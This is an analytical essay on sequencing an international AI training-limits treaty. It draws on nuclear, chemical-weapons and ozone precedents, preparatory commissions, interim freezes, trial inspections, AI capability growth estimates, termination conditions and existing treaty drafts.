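The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was more like a compute cap, because it limited American and Soviet underground explosions to 150 kilotons. The two governments signed it in July 1974 but set the limit to begin on 31 March 1976. In the last months before that date, the United States set off several explosions above the limit, including one of at least 500 kilotons on 14 March. France tested six times between September 1995 and January 1996, and China tested in July 1996, eight weeks before the comprehensive test ban opened for signature.

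In 2023, Chinese internet companies reportedly ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia AI chips because they expected tighter American export controls.

This evidence is thin because there are few cases, the governments might have carried out many of the tests anyway, and the chip buyers were reacting to a rival's export rules rather than to a treaty. But the buyers and the weapons laboratories saw a limit coming and could speed up their purchases or tests, and AI companies facing a cap would be in the same position.

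Negotiators could remove much of the reward for rushing by choosing an early reference date, such as the day of adoption. The treaty might forbid anyone to use a model that exceeded the cap if its developer trained it after that date, and require owners to declare all chips they had bought since then. A company could still rush, but it would risk spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model it soon had to switch off. This deterrent works only if companies expect the treaty to take effect. It also wouldn't prevent harm from a model that is dangerous during training, before anyone uses it.

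### Duties and pledges during the gap

Signing a treaty creates only a weak duty not to defeat its object and purpose. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, states that have ratified also have this duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not "unduly delayed". The test ban treaty is still not in force after thirty years, so a state that ratified it could argue that the delay has ended this duty.

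The duty also requires much less than compliance with the treaty. If a signatory let a company train one model at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the Training Limits Treaty could still restrain every later run, so its purpose would not be defeated. Letting a company build superintelligence would defeat that purpose permanently. Most rushed runs would fall between these cases, and usually no court has the power to decide whether they breach the duty. A government can also end its duty by announcing that it will not join the treaty, as the United States did with the Arms Trade Treaty.

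Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban commission, has described the duty in different ways. In April 2026 he acknowledged that the treaty was not yet legally binding and said that states were largely keeping their political commitments, according to Altun and Oran (2026), in *Türkiye, nükleer deneme karşıtı anlaşmanın güçlü destekçilerinden biri*. In November he told Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, that signing commits a country to the treaty's aims, so all 188 signatories have already undertaken not to test. His more cautious April account fits recent events better. The United States has signed the treaty, yet in late 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to begin nuclear tests, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026).

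Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, and the parts they apply are legally binding. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. In 1994 Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, but never ratified it. Arbitrators held that the treaty had still applied provisionally, and in 2014 they ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that Russia had broken up.

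A state can easily leave this arrangement by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. Legislatures may also object to a government applying a treaty before they have approved it. In the United States, the president could probably share official data on chips provisionally, but a cap on companies would still need a law from Congress. For an AI treaty, provisional application therefore suits reporting duties better than the cap.

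Governments can also make **parallel unilateral pledges**, which need no ratification. When the 150-kiloton limit was due to begin in 1976, neither superpower had ratified the threshold treaty, so each announced that it would observe the limit anyway. The pledges lasted until the treaty entered into force in 1990, although the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons. Wasil and colleagues point out that compliance was hard to confirm because inspections had already stopped.

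Most such pledges are political, but a public pledge can also be legally binding. In 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had legally bound itself by publicly announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. A government that wants its AI pledge to be legally binding can therefore say publicly that it intends to be bound. A political pledge tends to last only as long as other governments keep theirs. For example, China and Russia say they observe a moratorium on nuclear testing, but AP reports that a Russian deputy foreign minister has said Russia would resume testing if the United States did so first.

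An interim freeze holds an activity at its present level while governments negotiate or ratify a treaty. In 1958 Eisenhower proposed suspending nuclear tests, and the three nuclear powers of the time stopped testing without a treaty or inspections. The freeze ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and within two months it had exploded the largest bomb in history. The SALT I interim agreement, which froze missile launchers for five years, was stronger because it bound both superpowers while they worked on a longer-term treaty.

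On the day they signed the Training Limits Treaty, the United States and China could agree not to train any model larger than the largest existing one for two years, or until the treaty took effect. This would prevent most of the rush to train larger models before the treaty's limits apply, without forcing either country to cut back at once. It would also let Chinese companies catch up with the American frontier, so the United States might resist it. The fixed end date should help, because neither country would be accepting a permanent disadvantage.

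### How the test-ban commission works

A preparatory commission can build what a treaty will need before the treaty is in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, because nine states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Its signatories set up a preparatory commission on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature. The commission uses the initials of the body it is preparing, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which will not exist until the treaty is in force.

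The legal basis of the test ban's preparatory commission is a short text, CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996). Every state that signs the treaty becomes a member and pays dues based on the UN scale, and a state that is a year late in paying loses its vote. The commission can make agreements with governments in its own name. Members try to decide by consensus, but if they fail, the chairman postpones the vote for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority can decide matters of substance. No single state can therefore block the commission's work the way India was able to block the test ban in the Conference on Disarmament.

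The commission's first session broke up on 22 November 1996 without agreement on a budget, a structure or staff, because regions and leading countries were competing for senior posts, according to *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* (Johnson, 1996). The delegates did approve an agreement with Austria to host the secretariat, the Acronym Institute reported. They met again in March 1997, and the secretariat opened in Vienna on 17 March. The provisional budget for the rest of that year included about $7.2 million for staff, according to CTBTO documents.

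The secretariat had 325 staff at the end of 2025, and its 2026 budget is $139.3 million, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). About 80% of the commission's budget goes to verification. The $139.3 million would buy roughly 4,500 H100 chips at their 2025 price, far fewer than a leading AI company uses. Funding is a weak point. Members had paid only about 84% of their 2025 dues by the end of that year, down from about 95% a year earlier, and much of the monitoring equipment is getting old.

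The commission's main achievement is a network that monitors the ground, oceans and air for vibrations from nuclear explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. The commission had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations by the end of 2025. Floyd told Kommersant that the network can detect an explosion anywhere in the world equivalent to 500 tons of TNT, about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Its designers had aimed for 1,000 tons. The treaty also bans explosions with yields close to zero, which the network will never detect.

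States that have not ratified the treaty have helped to build the network. Russia completed its 32 facilities in December 2023, shortly after revoking its ratification, and still sends their data to Vienna. The commission certified a Chinese station in 2025. The last American station, in Antarctica, followed in October 2026, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026).

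Their cooperation has kept the network running, but it may also weaken the case for ratifying. Signatories already receive the data, and 22 countries have agreements to use it for tsunami warnings, so a government that ratifies gains little extra information.

States cannot yet request an inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because that right begins only when the treaty enters into force. The United States has accused China of secret nuclear tests, which China denies, and nobody can send inspectors to find out. In the meantime, the treaty's preparatory commission practises inspections. In October and November 2026 it held an exercise in Namibia, its third on this scale after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, as CTBTO (2025) had announced. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part. The organisers planted evidence of an imaginary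 test, and one team searched for it while others played the inspected state and the governments that had requested the inspection.

The exercise also depended on a host country, and the commission had to postpone it when Sri Lanka withdrew in February 2025. The commission's members have been working on the inspectors' manual for almost thirty years, and it is still a draft. Without a date for entry into force, they have little reason to settle the hardest questions about what inspectors may do.

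### How the chemical-weapons commission handed over

The commission for the Chemical Weapons Convention worked from 1993 to 1997 and completed its task. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), its members had a report by December 1993 warning that early entry into force would strain the secretariat, especially in buying and testing equipment, setting up a laboratory, and recruiting and training inspectors. In March 1996 they authorised the executive secretary to arrange inspector training with each member state that offered facilities. They also adopted the health and safety rules drafted for the future organisation and applied them to the commission's own staff, OPCW records show.

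Hungary's ratification meant the Convention would take effect on 29 April 1997, which gave the commission a fixed date to work towards. On 14 May, the Convention's parties decided to transfer the commission's property, functions and recommendations to the permanent body, according to OPCW's *Preparatory Commission*. Inspections began in June. The OPCW's inspectors can now carry out a challenge inspection at twelve hours' notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse. Much of the expertise existed before 29 April, but the commission had no such right of access.

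The test-ban commission has similar instructions for its handover. Its property and obligations will pass to the permanent organisation at the first conference of the treaty's parties, and the commission will close when that conference ends. A signatory that has not ratified by then will lose its full vote in the commission and will not be a member of the permanent organisation, which may encourage some late ratifications.

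Individual governments can prepare in the same way. The United States set up an agency in January 1988 to carry out inspections under the INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The treaty took effect that June. The agency trained American inspectors and escorted Soviet inspectors around American sites.

### What an AI commission could do

An AI preparatory commission could detect less from a distance than the test-ban commission can. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, so the test-ban network can detect it without entering the country responsible. A training run produces no such signal. Satellites can locate a large data centre and may help to estimate how much power it uses, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues would start chip monitoring with this distinction.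 The AI commission would therefore depend much more on access to sites, whereas the test-ban commission can still only rehearse on-site inspections because its treaty is not in force.

The table divides its work by what would need the consent of the states and companies involved and what would need binding rights.

| Task | Possible from the first day | Needs binding access rights |
|---|---|---|
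| Chip register | Design a common form; collect voluntary declarations; compare them with trade records | Search for undeclared chips; demand sales records from unwilling companies |
| Trial inspections | Practise at data centres whose owners volunteer | Inspect suspected sites at short notice |
| Common evaluation methods | Agree how to count FLOP; test published models | Test unreleased models; examine training code and logs |
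| Inspector training | Recruit staff; teach them in facilities that members lend | Send them to sites over an owner's objection |
| Monitoring of chip use | Build prototypes and try to cheat them on the commission's own chips | Install them in companies' data centres |

Expecting work to begin on the first day is slightly optimistic, since the test-ban commission took four months to open an office. The AI treaty's negotiators could save time by settling the budget and senior posts before signature.

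An AI commission could secure some binding rights of access before the treaty took effect by signing agreements with individual states. The test-ban commission has signed agreements or arrangements with 50 of the 89 states that host its facilities, and 42 are in force. They govern maintenance and upgrades at the stations and exempt the commission from taxes and customs duties. An AI commission could make a similar agreement with Canada that let inspectors enter two named data centres four times a year. The agreement would bind the Canadian government without the treaty, but the government might need a domestic law to make the data centres' owners cooperate. Inspectors would not gain access this way in a country that refused to sign an agreement.

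A few projects in 2025 tried out parts of this work. In July, government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Britain and other countries completed their third joint testing exercise, which examined how AI agents behave in different languages. That experience would help in developing common evaluation methods, although China does not belong to the network that ran the exercise. In late 2025 Nvidia developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from the time its signals take to reach the company's servers. The software could help to check a chip register, but it does not show what a chip is computing, and a government might distrust a tool that a foreign company controls.

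A trial inspection could test whether inspectors can tell what the chips are doing, which is the harder question. Following the Namibian model, one team would hide a forbidden training run among ordinary work at a volunteer's data centre, and inspectors would try to find it. The trial need not be expensive. If an H100 chip sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the treaty's limit, would take 2,000 chips 29 days. A scaled-down run of 10²² FLOP would take 100 chips about three days. The commission could therefore repeat the small run many times, hiding it in different ways. It could then try the full-sized run once or twice, because an inspection method that works on 100 chips may fail on thousands.

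The organisers should also record any information the inspectors learned but did not need. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on AI agents designed to obey treaties, lists intrusive monitoring among the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI, because it can expose sensitive information. If inspectors found the hidden run but also saw a customer's data or a company's training methods, the commission could change the procedure and test it again before any government had to admit inspectors to a site it wanted to protect.

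## Should limits on AI come in phases or all at once?

Even though a preparatory commission can get inspectors ready, negotiators still have to decide what a treaty requires on the day it takes effect. The Training Limits Treaty could impose its cap at once, or it could start with chip registration and inspections and add the cap once those work. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons in 1946 and never agreed on an order.

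### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses. The Assembly wanted the Commission to work in "separate stages", so that success in each would create the confidence needed for the next. These stages were in substance phases, because each would bring new obligations.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a phased plan that Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime research office, drew up in November 1945. Countries would first share basic science, then exchange information on their raw materials and facilities and admit UN inspectors. The United States would convert its atomic bombs to peaceful uses only at the end.

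In March 1946 a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer thought inspections alone would not be enough. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which contains the plan, acknowledges that governments would need considerable time to adopt it and more time to put it into operation.

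President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, and Baruch made it tougher. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he left the exact phases to the authority's charter, but the order was clear:

- The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits, and bring them under its control.
- It would manage the dangerous plants and license and inspect the rest. The United States would hand over information and control as each phase required.
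- Once the system was working, with penalties for violations, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share the rest of its know-how.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. The table compares the two plans. Some of the Soviet details come from *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that month.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
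|---|---|---|
| What comes first | International control of materials and plants | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| When existing bombs go | After the control system works | Within three months |
| Who punishes violations | An international system that no state can veto | Each state, under laws it passes within six months |
| Who takes the first risk | The Soviet Union, by revealing its resources | The United States, by giving up its bombs |

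The United States wanted controls in place first because it was sending its troops home while large Soviet forces remained in Europe. It would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history page from the US Department of Energy. If the United States had destroyed its bombs in three months while the Soviet Union was secretly building one, no inspectors would have been in place to detect it.

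Moscow had the opposite worry. The survey would have shown the Americans how much uranium the Soviet Union had and where, and they could then have abandoned the process with their bombs intact. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism, saying that the Soviet Union held only "two cards", American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and would have to show both at once under the plan. Inspections could also have revealed targets for an attack, and Zaidi and Dafoe name several American generals who favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb.

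The Soviet position softened a little during the autumn. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Gromyko still demanded an early, separate ban. Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, a collection of reporting from that year, records that the commission's final report instead put the ban inside a single control treaty. At the end of December ten members voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

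The talks continued for more than two years without getting closer to a treaty. In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet Union offered to let the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, but it still insisted on its veto, and the Western majority refused. That November the UN General Assembly expressed "deep concern at the impasse". In 1949 the commission's working committee decided that more study would be useless until the great powers agreed, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August.

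A better sequence would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little urgency. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that only radically different circumstances could have produced an agreement. But the dispute over sequence was real, and it would have troubled even two governments that sincerely wanted a deal.

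### The risk of moving first

The country that gives something up first risks that the other won't follow. Breaking a large concession into small ones reduces this risk. Suppose two countries each have to give up advantages worth 100 units. If one gives up everything at once and the other then cheats, the first country loses 100. If they take turns giving up 10 units at a time, the first country loses only 10 before it can stop.

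Small steps also give the second country a reason to continue. If it cheated on its first step, it would save 10 but lose a net gain of 5 on each of the nine remaining steps, or 45 in total. This incentive weakens as fewer steps remain. At the ninth step, cheating would still save 10 but forfeit only 5. The first country can foresee this and may refuse to take the ninth step. The eighth step then becomes the last, and the same reasoning can rule out each earlier step in turn. To prevent this, the countries need some benefit worth at least 10 that continues only while both comply, such as access to each other's chips and markets.

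Some concessions are hard to make in stages. A country can destroy a tenth of its missiles, but once it has revealed where its uranium is, it cannot take the information back. This made the Soviet Union's first step under the Baruch Plan, revealing its uranium, unusually risky, whereas the United States could have resumed making bombs.

An AI treaty that began with a chip register would have a similar imbalance. Early in the process, China would have to disclose how many smuggled chips it had, while the United States would make its largest sacrifice later, when the cap stopped its companies' biggest training runs. American negotiators could reduce China's risk by pairing the register with a cap. For example, on the day both governments opened their registers, both could also stop any run larger than the largest already completed. The situation is more balanced than in 1946, since both countries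 already have advanced models and large numbers of chips.

A country can also take a first step alone, if the step is small enough to be safe. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, recommends a Cold War idea called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, or GRIT, in which one power makes a voluntary concession and keeps trying to persuade its rivals to match it. In June 1963, for instance, President Kennedy promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the Partial Test Ban within two months. McNamara thinks the EU is most likely to try this with AI, because it lags behind and would benefit from a slower race. But because the EU lags behind, its restraint would give Washington and Beijing little to respond to. A first step by the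 United States would have more effect, but the country would also have to give up more.

### From the ozone convention to the Montreal Protocol

Governments successfully protected the ozone layer in stages. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to freeze their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

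Negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol and opened it for signature a year before the Vienna Convention entered into force in September 1988. Governments that start with a framework convention on AI could likewise negotiate a cap while countries are still ratifying the convention.

The Protocol also had a quick way to tighten its limits. A two-thirds majority of parties, together representing at least half of consumption, could adjust the limits on chemicals the Protocol already covered. The adjustment bound every party without a new ratification. Adding new chemicals required an amendment, which each state had to ratify. The parties used both procedures in London in June 1990. The adjustments, which turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, took effect in about eight months, while the amendment took more than two years. In 1992 the parties moved the main phase-out date for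 industrialised countries forward to 1996.

### From SALT to START

The United States and the Soviet Union also limited their missiles gradually, but much more slowly. They began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969 and in 1972 agreed to freeze the number of missile launchers for five years. The freeze did not limit warheads, so both sides put several on one missile. SALT II set lower ceilings in 1979, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate never voted on the treaty. The two governments mostly observed it anyway until 1986.

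The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, was the first treaty to require deep cuts in strategic nuclear weapons. By then each country had more than 10,000 strategic warheads, far more than when the SALT negotiations began. START limited each to 6,000 and allowed on-site inspections. The original text scheduled the reductions in three phases over seven years and set a ceiling for each phase. The treaty entered into force in December 1994, 25 years after the first SALT meeting.

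### Trust or shallow commitments?

Supporters of phased limits can point to what governments learned as earlier treaties developed in stages. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites they used to watch each other, and they set up a commission to discuss suspected violations. Later treaties relied on similar arrangements. The ozone agreements gave governments a common scientific assessment and gave industry time to develop substitutes. In both cases, officials also got to know the people they would later negotiate with.

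Critics reply that governments may settle for easy promises and stop there. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because the treaties ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Compliance with an undemanding treaty is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with a demanding one. SALT I fits this criticism quite well, because each superpower accepted a limit on launchers while expanding its arsenal in a way the agreement allowed.

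The two sequences don't settle the argument. The ozone limits probably became stricter because the scientific evidence grew more alarming, only a few companies made the chemicals, and those companies found substitutes they could sell. START followed a change in Soviet leadership as well as two decades of talks. Governments reused the ozone design for climate change, with a framework convention in 1992 and protocols to follow, but global emissions were higher three decades later. A weak first treaty seems to lead to a strong one when stricter limits become less costly or fear of the danger rises, and not simply because governments are used to cooperating.

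Fear of AI may well rise, but a cap could also require countries to give up more as AI becomes more capable, and companies have no obvious substitute to sell. Adding a cap to a treaty that began with reporting alone might therefore be harder in its fifth year than in its first.

### The speed objection

Small steps also take time, and AI may change too quickly for them. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) estimates that the length of task AI can do alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double six times during a two-year ratification, a 64-fold increase. If the best model at signature could do a task that takes a skilled person 16 hours, the best model at entry into force could do one that takes 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

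The ozone path was fast by the standards of diplomacy, but it still took 46 months from the signing of the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol's entry into force. If an AI treaty took as long, AI would go through more than eleven doublings in that time. Any gradual route faces this problem, including the six-step path drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours a halt.

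The factor of 64 is an extrapolation and depends heavily on the doubling time. Most such estimates draw on work by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

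| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4 times | Almost 300 times |
| Four months | 3 times | 64 times |
| Seven months | 2 times | 11 times |

All these figures have limitations. A model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough to work alone on anything important. The tests are mainly software tasks with clear answers, which are easier to score than most office work and may be easier for AI. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) corrected a choice in METR's earlier method. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is only about six weeks of progress, or slightly less, if horizons double every four months.

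A more serious problem is that METR can no longer measure the best models well. It considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026). The UK AI Security Institute estimates that time horizons double every 4.2 months on a stricter version of the measure, which requires an 80% success rate (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026). No later reading appears to have replaced these estimates, so it is uncertain whether the four-month trend continued through the second half of 2026.

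The objection holds even at the slowest rate in the table, because an elevenfold increase in two years would still leave governments enforcing limits they had designed for much weaker systems. But a complete treaty takes longer to negotiate than a partial one, so rapid progress is a stronger argument against a first phase with no limits than it is for doing everything at once. Finke points out that governments had time to begin the ozone process with research because the damage built up slowly and at a roughly steady rate. He thinks an AI agreement should restrict development from the first phase and leave other questions until later.

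### Three ways to keep up

**Adjustable thresholds** would let the parties change the cap as methods improve. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 2.5 × 10²³ after two years to hold capabilities steady. The Training Limits Treaty could include a schedule of such cuts in its original text, with the cap falling automatically unless the parties voted to stop it, or it could copy the Montreal adjustment rule. The United States and China would probably want a veto over adjustments. That would weaken the rule but might not make it useless, since either country could still prefer a lower cap to an uncontrolled race.

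After five years of halving, the cap would be about 3 × 10²² FLOP. At the speed assumed for trial inspections in the previous section, 16 H100 chips could finish a run of that size in about eight weeks. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep that many chips outside a monitored facility, so inspectors could no longer enforce the cap by watching large data centres. Lowering the cap would therefore work for several years, but a longer agreement would need much closer control of chips or limits on research.

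**Limits triggered by capability** avoid using computing power as a stand-in for danger. Finke's examples are bans on AI that can copy itself without help, do a large share of today's mental work or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. Such limits would not go out of date when algorithms improved. But nobody has yet defined these capabilities in a way that a determined company could not get around, and governments would disagree about which ones are too useful to ban. Testers also can't find a capability until a model has it, and by then the developer has done most of the training. For these reasons, Finke prefers a cap that inspectors can verify, with conditions for changing it. Capability tests could still serve as a second trigger that stopped a training run even if it was below the cap.

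**A freeze first**, of the kind described in the previous section, would give negotiators time to work out the details. It is the only one of the three options that can start before ratification, and it needs less agreement because the parties only have to agree not to exceed the present level for now, without deciding what level is safe. The main danger is that a fuller treaty never takes effect. The SALT I negotiators expected one within five years, but the resulting treaty, SALT II, never entered into force. A freeze also wouldn't stop algorithms from improving, so a falling cap or limits on research would have to follow fairly soon.

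The freeze and the falling cap work well together, with the cap replacing the freeze when the treaty enters into force. Phases would still be useful for inspections, which governments could extend from declared data centres to suspected ones as they gained experience.

### When should the limits end?

If governments impose a cap at the start, they will also want to know how they can get out of it. Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which allows a higher cap, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement altogether. He looked for termination conditions in eight treaties or pairs of treaties:

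- START
- the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships
- the Non-Proliferation Treaty
- the nuclear ban treaty of 2017
- the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty
- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the Paris Agreement
- the Vienna Convention on ozone with its Montreal Protocol

None of these treaties sets criteria for deciding that its purpose is complete and the whole treaty can end. Their clauses deal mostly with time limits or with a single state that wants to leave. Several of the arms treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea used such a clause to announce its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other parties still don't accept that it has left. It is understandable that governments omitted criteria for ending these treaties, because they mostly wanted the limits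 to be permanent. A cap on AI is different if its supporters want development to resume once it is safe.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. He ranks accuracy highest, meaning how well a condition tracks the real danger even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper. Second is preservation of sovereignty, which is how much freedom the condition leaves each state to change course. Third is verifiability, which is whether all parties can tell that the condition has been met. Fourth is precedent, which is whether earlier treaties have successfully used something similar. The table gives his ratings.

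| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparing for the risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
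| Conditions that a later body will write | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some are open to question. For example, he rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable but admits that it may be hard to tell whether an AI system or its user caused a particular harm. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose. More importantly, an absence of incidents under the cap is weak evidence of what would happen if it were lifted.

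Progress in preparing for the risks is the most accurate basis for raising a treaty's cap, but it is hard to test. Finke describes one trial in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. Nobody got past its safeguards on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that raised its cap after the first result would have acted too early.

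Nobody can yet write good conditions for relaxing the cap, so Finke proposes keeping it in force for a first period of five years while a new organisation drafts them. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest builders have put up a leading data centre in about that time, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

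The proposal sensibly puts the limit first and leaves the hardest question for later, but letting the agreement expire by default is risky. It ends after five years unless the parties agree to continue, so a government that wants to resume training can reject every set of conditions. The organisation's work would then matter only if all the important parties already wanted the cap to last. The recommendation also covers raising the cap but not lowering it, although better algorithms could make a fixed cap much less effective within five years.

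The Training Limits Treaty could reverse the default and keep its cap until the United States, China and two-thirds of the other parties approved conditions for raising it. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen group of parties might be enough. With the default reversed, either leading power could block a loosening of the cap instead of its continuation, which would make the cap more durable but harder to accept at the outset. Governments would probably insist on a withdrawal clause in return. With only four months' notice, a leading power could still bring down the treaty before the others had time to negotiate a replacement.

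## Which stages are missing from existing AI treaty proposals?

Researchers and campaigners have published at least six AI treaty proposals since 2023. These cover limits, inspections and penalties in detail, and Finke works out how an agreement might end, but most drafts have little on how one would begin. This section compares four of the proposals clause by clause, and only one of them has a clause on signature, ratification or entry into force.

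### What the proposals would limit

The most detailed draft is the 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It closely follows *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Tentative Draft* says that its drafters are not policymakers and are "not well-versed in international law", which may explain some of what is missing.

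Andrea Miotti drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* in 2023. Scholefield and colleagues outline a "conditional AI safety treaty", which would pause a model's development only if government testers found it too risky. They also describe Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) and a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, which Duncan Cass-Beggs and others wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

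| Proposal | What it would restrict or supervise | What it would ban | Main institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Runs above 10²⁴; further training of existing models above 10²³; research toward superintelligence | A council of the United States and China, with a technical body |
| Book version | As above | As above | An agency with a 15-member council |
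| Miotti's treaty | Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developing, possessing or using systems above 10²⁴; human-level AI | An agency that the parties would negotiate later |
| TAISC | Models above 10²³ FLOP, which only a joint laboratory could develop | Models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | An international commission |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Models above a threshold that government AI safety institutes would set | Continued development of any model the institutes judge unacceptably risky | A network of those institutes |
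| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | Models above a "tolerable" level of risk, which only a joint laboratory could develop | Models of "unacceptable" risk, until adequate controls exist | An international joint laboratory |

The MIRI agreement and Miotti's treaty set the same ceiling but treat existing models differently. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Their agreement lets people keep using these models, partly because nobody could recall those that anyone can download. Article II of Miotti's treaty requires each party to prohibit the possession and use of any system above the ceiling, with no exception for older ones. A government that ratified it would have to take many leading AI products away from its citizens.

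The proposals also differ on who would join first. MIRI's agreement begins with the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues think their treaty would need both countries to be effective, and they report that PauseAI, a campaign group, would prioritize the same two, then the European Union. The book version sets no order, but it reserves council seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

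Under Article XIII of Miotti's treaty, any two states could bring it into force. If Norway ratified first and Costa Rica deposited the second ratification on 1 March 2027, the treaty would enter into force for both on 30 April. They would have to ban the use of most leading models at home, while American and Chinese companies could keep training larger ones. Since the first states to join would lose the most and gain very little safety, other governments would have a good reason to wait.

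The framework convention differs in that states could join it before agreeing on the limits. Cass-Beggs and others list nine possible protocols, covering how to share the benefits of AI, deal with its global risks and make legitimate decisions about it. The ozone and climate treaties show that starting with a convention can lead to strict protocols or to weak ones.

### MIRI's six stages

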